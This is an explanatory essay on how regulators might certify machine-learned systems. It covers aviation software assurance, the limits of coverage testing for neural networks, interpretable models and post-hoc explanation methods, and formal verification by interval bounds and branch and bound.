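# Explanations versus Formal Guarantees as the Basis for Certifying Learned Systems

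## What certification demands, and why learned systems do not fit it

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or a body it has accredited, that a product meets stated requirements. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, while the US Food and Drug Administration clears or approves medical devices and EU product law uses the term conformity assessment. In each case, one party must produce evidence before the product reaches the public, and another must judge whether that evidence is good enough.

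A learned system contains at least one component whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Regulators now have to decide what evidence is enough to approve such a system. Some people want it to be possible to understand how the system reaches its outputs. Others want mathematical proof that the outputs stay within stated limits, and a third group relies on measured performance and on monitoring the system in use. They disagree because the established way of approving safety-critical software assumes that a person wrote down the software's behaviour, which nobody did for a learned component.

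### The certificate and the burden of proof

Civil aviation applies the established method most strictly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees the safety, design, production and airworthiness of all civil aviation products. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) explains that Part 21 of the federal aviation rules governs the approval of an aircraft type, and that large transport aeroplanes must also meet the standards of Part 25. In the EU, the regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and a framework regulation makes certification the primary method of verifying compliance, according to *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025).

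The central US rule for on-board equipment is that items must "perform their intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions", as quoted in *AFE 87* (2020) from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative of aircraft makers, suppliers and agencies. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance, and the authority can refuse certification without finding a fault. For an automated flight-control function, AVSI lists rain, icing, snow, dust, changing light, odd viewing angles and ageing sensors among the conditions to cover, and adds that the full list can be infinite.

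Applicants therefore have to define an operational design domain, the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which they give evidence. The certificate covers only those conditions. Carmakers use the term for the roads, speeds, weather and places in which an automated vehicle may drive. For a learned component, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a description of the inputs for which engineers design the component's behaviour.

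Regulations mostly fix the goal and leave the method open. A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. For airborne software, the usual one is DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA both recognise (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). Applicants may propose another method. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that the avionics executive Jon Damush, speaking at a 2025 industry panel, called a recurring phrase in the US rules, "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", a skeleton key for new technology.

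The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on the component's assurance level, which is the rigour the authority demands based on how severe a failure would be. *DesCert* (2022) lists the levels for software: A where a failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E where a failure has no effect on safety. Only levels A to D carry objectives.

The levels substitute for a software failure rate, which nobody has. Safety engineers estimate how often a pump or a sensor will fail, but AVSI notes that they assign no such rate to software. They assume instead that a suitably rigorous development process keeps design errors out, so the assurance depends entirely on that process.

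### How conventional software earns approval

If an aircraft needs a landing-gear warning, the engineers first write a high-level requirement that the system shall sound a warning when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and the gear is not down. They then refine it into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. The engineers must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to code.

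*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes the testing that follows in two steps. Engineers first derive tests from the requirements, not from the code, and check that every requirement has tests. They then run the tests and record which parts of the code were exercised, a measurement called structural coverage. A gap in coverage means that either a requirement is missing or the code contains behaviour nobody specified.

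The depth of the measurement rises with the assurance level. In the warning example, one test with the aircraft low and the gear up runs every statement, which is enough for statement coverage, the demand at level C. Decision coverage also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and here that takes three tests:

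| Below 1,000 feet | Gear not down | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | sounds |
| yes | no | silent |
| no | yes | silent |

The first and second rows isolate the gear, and the first and third isolate the height. DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A and decision coverage at level B, as *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) reports. Level D has no structural coverage objective.

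According to AVSI, requirements-based testing and a transparent structure together support two claims, that the software does what its requirements state and that it does nothing else. Testing can partly support the first claim without access to the code, but the second depends on being able to inspect the software and account for every part of it.

### Three learned systems

Three examples show how far this method extends. The first is a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is level D, and the FAA has agreed on a means of compliance for it. Engineers can still compare the network's answers with those of the conventional algorithm.

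Correct behavior is harder to specify for a chest X-ray classifier, which takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of several findings, such as a collapsed lung. The standard of correctness is usually a radiologist's label, and radiologists sometimes disagree. No one can write a finding as a rule about pixel values, which is why developers use a learned system.

The third example is a large language model, a network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. It can answer questions, write software or summarise a patient's file, and other companies build it into products that its maker never sees. Such a general-purpose model has no complete list of intended functions, and many requests have no single right answer.

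### Where the method breaks

All three are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing nodes. A node takes numbers a₁ to aₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant b, and passes the result through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A common choice of f, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Engineers choose the layout and the data but not the weights.

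Learned systems first fail to fit certification at the level of detailed requirements. A manufacturer can still write that the classifier shall detect a given share of collapsed lungs, but a dataset replaces the detailed statement of how to do it. AVSI takes up a question from the automotive literature: what is the specification for recognising a pedestrian? Its project members concluded that a training set cannot serve as that specification at present, since the set may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will meet. Human review also becomes less reliable. Reviewers can read a written requirement and object to it, but they may miss what matters when they inspect the data, because changes to an image too slight for a person to see can make a network fail.

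Learned systems also lack traceability. The small network that AVSI uses as a teaching example has three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes and two outputs, which makes 102 weights. An engineer can print them all, but none corresponds to a sentence in a specification. The same report mentions that developers often prune more than 90% of a trained network with little loss of performance, and likens this to deleting dead code. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can explain why code is dead, whereas someone who prunes a network mostly finds out whether the removed parts mattered by measuring its performance afterwards.

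Structural coverage also fails, but because a network achieves it too easily. The code that runs a network is largely a loop that multiplies, adds and applies f, and every input runs all of it. Even if f chooses between zero and a positive value, a single input applies it at many nodes, so both branches almost always run. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked test input achieved 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to every neuron taking part, to some degree, in processing every input. In the landing-gear program, different behaviours lie in different branches, so a record of the branches taken shows which behaviours the tests have missed. A network's behaviours depend on its learned parameters instead, so full coverage shows almost nothing about which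 of them have been tested.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reviews coverage criteria designed for neural networks, which set test objectives in terms of neurons instead of lines of code. These criteria can guide the search for new test inputs. But unlike a gap in conventional code coverage, a neuron that stays inactive during testing does not point to a missing requirement or an unwanted function.

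Another repair is to redefine the terms, as in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes an attempt to fit a network that reads airport signs to the objectives of DO-178C at level C. The trained network serves as the low-level requirements, so the objective that such requirements exist counts as satisfied, and testing the network shows that they comply with the high-level requirements. The code then traces to the network. But DO-178C also requires tests to cover the low-level requirements, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* holds that nobody can demonstrate this when the requirements are a network. The runway-sign project offers coverage by a test dataset as evidence, which may be reasonable, but the argument then depends again on whether the data are good enough.

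Learned systems are hard to certify because we lack an account of what they do between the inputs someone has tried. People often blame randomness instead, but Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs of such models are neither random nor unpredictable. In the panel discussion Evans covered, Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said that his company freezes the network after training, so the same input always gives the same output.

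The loss also affects the system around the component. Aircraft designers guard against hardware faults by running the same software on several independent computers. AVSI points out that this strategy assumes the software itself is sound. Three copies of one network will all make the same mistake on the same input.

### How aviation reached this diagnosis

The AVSI project brought together Airbus, Boeing, Collins, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales with the FAA and NASA. Its members reviewed more than 150 papers and found plenty on machine learning but little on how to assure its safety. In their report, which AVSI released in June 2020, they concluded that a learned component should still meet the intent of the current standards, but that the existing guidance is not enough on its own. They expected the first learned systems in commercial aviation to stop learning before they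 enter service.

Ten months later two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, issued a joint statement of concerns, published as SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). The committee reviewed the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware to establish how and why each falls short for learned components. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that the existing standards are inadequate and that the industry must develop new means of compliance.

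Part of the statement, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, covers the same failures of requirements, traceability and the search for unintended behaviour. It adds that designers and users may be unable to interpret what the system does, that gaps in training data can cause unintended behaviour, and that a probabilistic component has to work alongside conventional systems whose designers assumed certainty.

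Regulators agree that traditional certification methods do not fit learned systems. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* statement on machine learning says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In November 2024, *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft still contained no AI components, not even in their entertainment systems. ED-324, the standard meant to close the gap in design assurance, was still under development according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

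Some engineers think the problem is overstated. Ford said at the same panel that he saw no need to reinvent assurance, because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. His view carries weight because his company spent more than a year working the cruise-altitude network through the process with the FAA. But that work was at level D, where structural coverage does not apply and the output reaches the aircraft only through a pilot, so it does not settle what would replace the missing evidence at level A.

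### Evidence that could fill the gap

Any replacement for the old method must support the same conclusions. The FAA's Overarching Properties initiative, which AVSI thought promising for machine learning, reduces them to three. The intended behaviour must be correct and complete. The implementation must match that behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Any part of the implementation that the intended behaviour does not require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues have since built an argument based on these properties for a learned system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. The applicant chooses the evidence for each property and has four main kinds to draw on.

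- An explanation is information given to a person about how a system came to its output; it can expose a network that relies on the wrong feature, but cannot show how the network will behave on inputs nobody has examined.
- A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, or holds with a stated probability; it reaches inputs that no one will ever test, but cannot show that the property was the right one to state.
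- A test measures how often the system is right on a sample of cases, and cannot vouch for conditions that the sample leaves out.
- A run-time monitor checks inputs or outputs during use and can raise an alarm, block an output or hand over to a fallback; it can contain an error that nobody understands, but only one that it can recognise in time.

Agogino and colleagues, writing at NASA to inform the FAA's guidance, recommend evidence from testing, formal methods and monitoring, and show which stage of a learned component's development each piece belongs to. They leave open how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality.

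## The case for requiring explanations

People who want certification to require explanations argue that testing can miss dangerous faults. A model can score well on its test data for a reason that would hurt someone in real use, and the score does not reveal that reason. Someone who can see how the model reaches its outputs may catch the fault before it does any harm.

### Right for the wrong reasons

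*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example, a healthcare project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted factors. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

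Another system in the project learned explicit rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The data did show this, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that rates them as low risk would recommend against admitting them, depriving them of the treatment that had kept them alive.

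The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to repair it, for example by retraining without the asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

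Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They trained an additive model of this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for a single feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. Training fits them to the data, so the model is a learned system, but a doctor can see what each of the 56 curves and maps adds to a patient's risk. The model's AUC on the test patients was 0.858, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

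The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph. The graphs also showed two patterns that the earlier project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. An expert can delete the term for any of these patterns, or redraw its curve, without changing the other terms.

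In later slides, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, who presumably wants to predict how patients fare under normal care. It becomes dangerous only when a doctor uses it to decide on that care. He also notes that learning the asthma pattern improves the model's score on the test set. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so more test data of the same kind would only have supported the faulty pattern. A tester would have had to suspect asthma in advance to find the problem, whereas the graph showed it to people who were not looking for it.

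Text classifiers can fail in the same way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes one trained to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but the paper's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. Its accuracy fell to 57% on web pages about the same two subjects. A chest X-ray classifier like the one in the earlier example can also learn a shortcut. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a network that responded to the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine.

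### Contesting, overruling and investigating

A person who wants to dispute a decision needs to know what it was based on. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, for 130 inputs with independent errors). Prisoners who cannot see how the score depends on the inputs will struggle to show that a typing error kept them in jail.

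An operator has to know when to overrule the system. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees a prediction of flu along with the symptoms behind it. Sneezing and headache count for flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If the doctor knows that the headache has another cause, the prediction deserves less weight. Operators also benefit from knowing what a model ignores. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many of them do not know COMPAS leaves it out.

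After an accident, an investigator wants to know why the system acted as it did. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, lists this among the uses for explanations of single decisions. Replaying the recorded input through a neural network reproduces the output, but the network, unlike conventional software, has no meaningful branches for the investigator to follow.

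Explanations can even reveal how a model handles cases that no test covered. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate was odd. It showed high risk at very low and very high rates, but no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The dataset apparently had a 0 for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured. If a hospital had entered actual heart rates, the model would have received values it was never trained on. Testing on patients from the same dataset could not have revealed this problem, because their records lacked those values too.

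This makes explanations attractive where nobody can write the detailed requirements that conventional certification relies on. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Jia, McDermid and colleagues study a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. They have no full specification to verify the model against, but they can check whether its predictions depend on valid clinical factors and agree with medical knowledge. They put the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making such evidence routine in the British health service. Jia and colleagues, more careful than some advocates, conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient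 in themselves" to assure safety.

### Readable models and explained models

Some people who call for explanations want developers to use a model that is readable in itself, like the additive pneumonia model. Others accept an opaque model if a separate method explains its outputs after training, which is known as post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models and that post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute.

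Her objection concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader does not know where. It can also reproduce the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But in such data race is correlated with age and criminal record, so the linear model could have used race to approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS did not use race itself.

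The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She offers a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
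3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A program found the rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Such problems are computationally hard in general, but this one took less than a minute to solve.

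The comparison is weaker than it looks because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The three rules therefore show that secrecy did not improve accuracy, but leave open whether complexity would. Rudin has better evidence from studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones, and from a 2018 credit-scoring contest in which readable models did as well as opaque ones.

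Rudin argues that a finite dataset usually leaves many different models almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and if it is large and varied, it probably contains one simple enough for people to read. This was mostly a conjecture when she wrote, but *Falling Trees* (2026) lists later papers that prove competitive simpler models exist for noisy tables. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute nearly the whole set of good small decision trees for a dataset, so that experts can pick one that fits what they know.

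Recent comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports results on 40 datasets, where an additive model of Caruana's type had a mean AUC of 0.919 and two leading opaque methods had 0.917. The small lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets, and the averages imply that the three were nearly equal on the real ones. But results depend heavily on which readable model is used. In *XNNTab* (2025), the opaque method XGBoost scored 0.64 on one dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a decision tree scored 0.45 and logistic regression 0.22. A neural network built to be interpretable matched XGBoost on that dataset, but on another it scored 0.88 to XGBoost's 0.94.

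Readable models also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds on 216 datasets and found that those explicitly constrained to be simple take significantly longer to train. Rudin acknowledges the extra effort but considers it small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or a hospital.

Her claim is less secure for images, where she concedes that deep learning brought major gains and that "readable" is harder to define. She points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photo, such as the head or throat, with the same parts in training photos. These networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. For language, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from the start around human-understandable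 concepts that performs within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with more computation.

Rudin bases two proposals for regulators on this argument. The stronger would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A certification authority could adopt the weaker rule without settling the debate, since it would only add one comparison to the application.

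### How post-hoc methods work

Post-hoc methods are the only option when an opaque model is already in use or when no readable model is good enough for the task. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that some of these methods have the great advantage of working on any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues' own method, LIME, fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one case. For a chest X-ray, the program divides the image into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation consists of the few patches with the largest weights. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

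L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L is the disagreement between f and g near x, and Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to x, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The attribution to feature i is

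φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the output moves when i arrives, and averaging over all possible orders.

Suppose a model uses two features. It puts a patient's risk at 0.10 with neither known, 0.30 with only A, 0.20 with only B, and 0.60 with both. Only two orders are possible:

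| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The attributions are 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, which add up to the full rise of 0.50. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only additive method that has this property, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's attribution when its contribution grows. A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.20 of the rise occurs only when both are present. SHAP splits that 0.20 evenly between them, so a reader who sees only the attributions cannot tell that part of the danger comes from the combination.

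Exact calculation is rarely possible. The 46 features of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets, so programs use samples. To estimate the output when some features are unknown, they often treat the features as independent, even though a patient's age and number of diseases are related.

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image matter most to the output. A common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixel accordingly. On an X-ray, the map might highlight the collapsed part of a lung or the word "portable". But the map shows only where the network is sensitive. Rudin prints two maps for one photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

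A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for another outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the next one. To find one, a program searches for an input x′ that yields the desired output y′ while staying close to the original x:

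minimise λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here d measures distance, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The best d favours changing only a few features, because people can follow such changes.

Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for a small network that predicted law students' grades. For some Black students, the counterfactual for an average grade included being white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

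### What an explanation must do to support a certificate

An explanation can support a certificate only if it is faithful to the model, a person can judge it, and that judgement is relevant to safety. The asthma graph met all three conditions. It was faithful because it was part of the model. Doctors could judge it because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Their judgement was relevant to safety because the error would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

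A readable model serves as its own faithful explanation, but the maker of an opaque model has to demonstrate that its explanations are faithful. Rudin points out that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell when it is wrong. A certificate also covers every input in the operational design domain, while a LIME or counterfactual explanation describes the model's behavior only around a single case. An applicant who relies on such methods must therefore argue that the explained cases represent the rest, just as testers must for the cases they test.

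Even a perfectly faithful explanation is useless to a reviewer who has nothing to compare it with. The pneumonia model's curve for age has a small jump at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether it reflects how doctors treat very old patients or is an accident of the data. They also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine one by one. Both models are readable, but a reviewer might still not recognize a wrong reason in either of them.

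The judgement affects safety only if it leads the developer to repair the model, the authority to narrow the permitted conditions, or the operator to overrule an output in time. It also has to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Finding a bad reason is strong evidence against a model, but finding good reasons in fifty explanations is much weaker evidence in its favour, because those fifty patients may not have included anyone with asthma.

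## The case for requiring proved properties

Supporters of formal guarantees want applicants for certification to prove that a system stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Such a guarantee does not depend on which cases someone examined.

Engineers proved properties of critical systems long before those systems included neural networks. Chip designers routinely use tools from formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems by mathematical proof. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked against a formal specification to guard against crashes and unsafe operations. According to *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), formal methods are already established in the certification of critical systems. Requiring proofs for learned components would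 extend the use of a kind of evidence that certification authorities know.

### What a proof gives the authority

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) says that a verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The tool then checks whether the system has that property in that environment. If it does not, the tool usually returns a counterexample, a specific case where the property fails. If it does, some tools also return a certificate, a record of the proof that someone else can check.

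The main attraction of a proved property is that it also covers inputs nobody tested. As *DeepSafe* (2017) notes, developers train and test a network on finite sets of inputs and then expect it to behave well on the rest. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so there are always untested points between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses an aircraft collision-avoidance system that engineers had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and considers this insufficient to show that a neural network doing the same job has no faulty behaviour.

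The authority can also recheck the result. It can quickly run a counterexample through the network, and it can check a certificate with its own software instead of trusting the applicant's. Neither check depends on anyone's impression of the model, whereas a reviewer of the pneumonia model had to decide whether a jump in risk at age 86 looked plausible, and two doctors might disagree about that.

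They can still disagree about whether the applicant proved the right thing. Seshia and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible to write a specification for the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians, the problem AVSI raised. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This property is easy to state and does not mention the learned component, but proving it requires a model of the environment. They admit that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. They suggest that designers work out which assumptions about the environment the proof needs, and have the car check during use that these still hold.

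### Local robustness

When nobody can define the right answer, engineers can still require that the answer be stable. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with radius δ, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. For a chest X-ray, the property means that no combination of changes to pixel brightness, each of at most δ, will alter the finding. Stating this property doesn't require a definition of a collapsed lung, which is one reason so much work on neural-network verification concerns robustness.

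A proof of local robustness shows only that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a chosen radius of one image. If the classifier mislabels an X-ray, it also mislabels every image within that radius. Katz and colleagues expect that people will have to set the acceptable radius separately for different inputs.

Some properties compare two inputs anywhere in the permitted range. To check such a property, engineers can give the verifier two copies of the network and have it search for a pair of inputs that violates the property. Katz and colleagues used this method for global robustness, the requirement that similar inputs always give similar outputs, but could prove it only for small networks. The same method could be used to check that a history of asthma never lowers a pneumonia patient's predicted risk. A proof would cover every possible patient, but, as with a test,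 someone would first have to think of checking the effect of asthma.

### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to prove a limit on a network's output is interval arithmetic. The verifier replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges forward through the layers. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output, where ReLU is short for the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero:

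h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input (1.0, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.2 and y is 1.4. If each input can move by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.

1. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0, so h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0.
2. The smallest value of x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 0 and the largest is 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
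3. The output y is therefore at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and at most 2 × 1.0 − 0 = 2.0.

This proves that y stays above 0. If the sign of y decides the label, the network is locally robust at (1.0, 0.2) with radius 0.1. The proof took six additions and subtractions for the hidden nodes and two more lines for the output.

The true range of y is narrower. Neither sum becomes negative for these inputs, so ReLU changes nothing and the network computes y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, which lies between 1.0 and 1.8. Interval arithmetic gave 0.8 because it combined the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1, although no input has both values. So y is above 0.9 for all these inputs, but this calculation does not prove it.

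A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. An unsound verifier could lead an authority to approve a dangerous system, whereas an incomplete one can only fail to prove that a good system meets its requirements. Since the applicant carries the burden of proof in certification, an authority can tolerate incompleteness much more easily than unsoundness.

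### Splitting into cases

A verifier can close the gap by dividing the inputs into smaller sets and bounding each one separately. This is called branch and bound. Here the verifier splits the range of x₁ and leaves x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3:

| Range of x₁ | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bounds on y | Is y above 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.80 to 2.00 | undecided |
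| 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 1.00 to 1.90 | proved |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.90 to 1.80 | undecided |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.95 to 1.70 | proved |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 1.00 to 1.75 | proved |

The verifier narrowly fails to prove the property for the lower half, so it splits that half again. The three proved pieces cover all the inputs, so the property holds. If the property had been "y is above 1.1", the search would have ended with a counterexample, such as the input (0.9, 0.3), where y is 1.0.

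Splitting the inputs does not always finish. The property "y is at least 1.0" is true, but the minimum of y is exactly 1.0. The verifier's lower bound on y for the lowest piece of the x₁ range stays slightly under 1.0, however finely it cuts that range.

The alternative is to split on the ReLUs. Each one is either active, passing its value on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is an ordinary linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method for finding the extremes of such formulas, gives the exact range. In the example both ReLUs are always active, so there is nothing to split and the exact answer comes at once. If each input can move by 0.2, x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −0.2 to 0.6 and the second ReLU could be in either state. The verifier then needs two cases:

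- Where h₂ is active, y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, which lies between 0.6 and 2.2.
- Where h₂ is inactive, y = 2x₁ − 2x₂, which lies between 1.2 and 2.0.

The exact range is therefore 0.6 to 2.2, while interval arithmetic alone gives 0.2 to 2.4.

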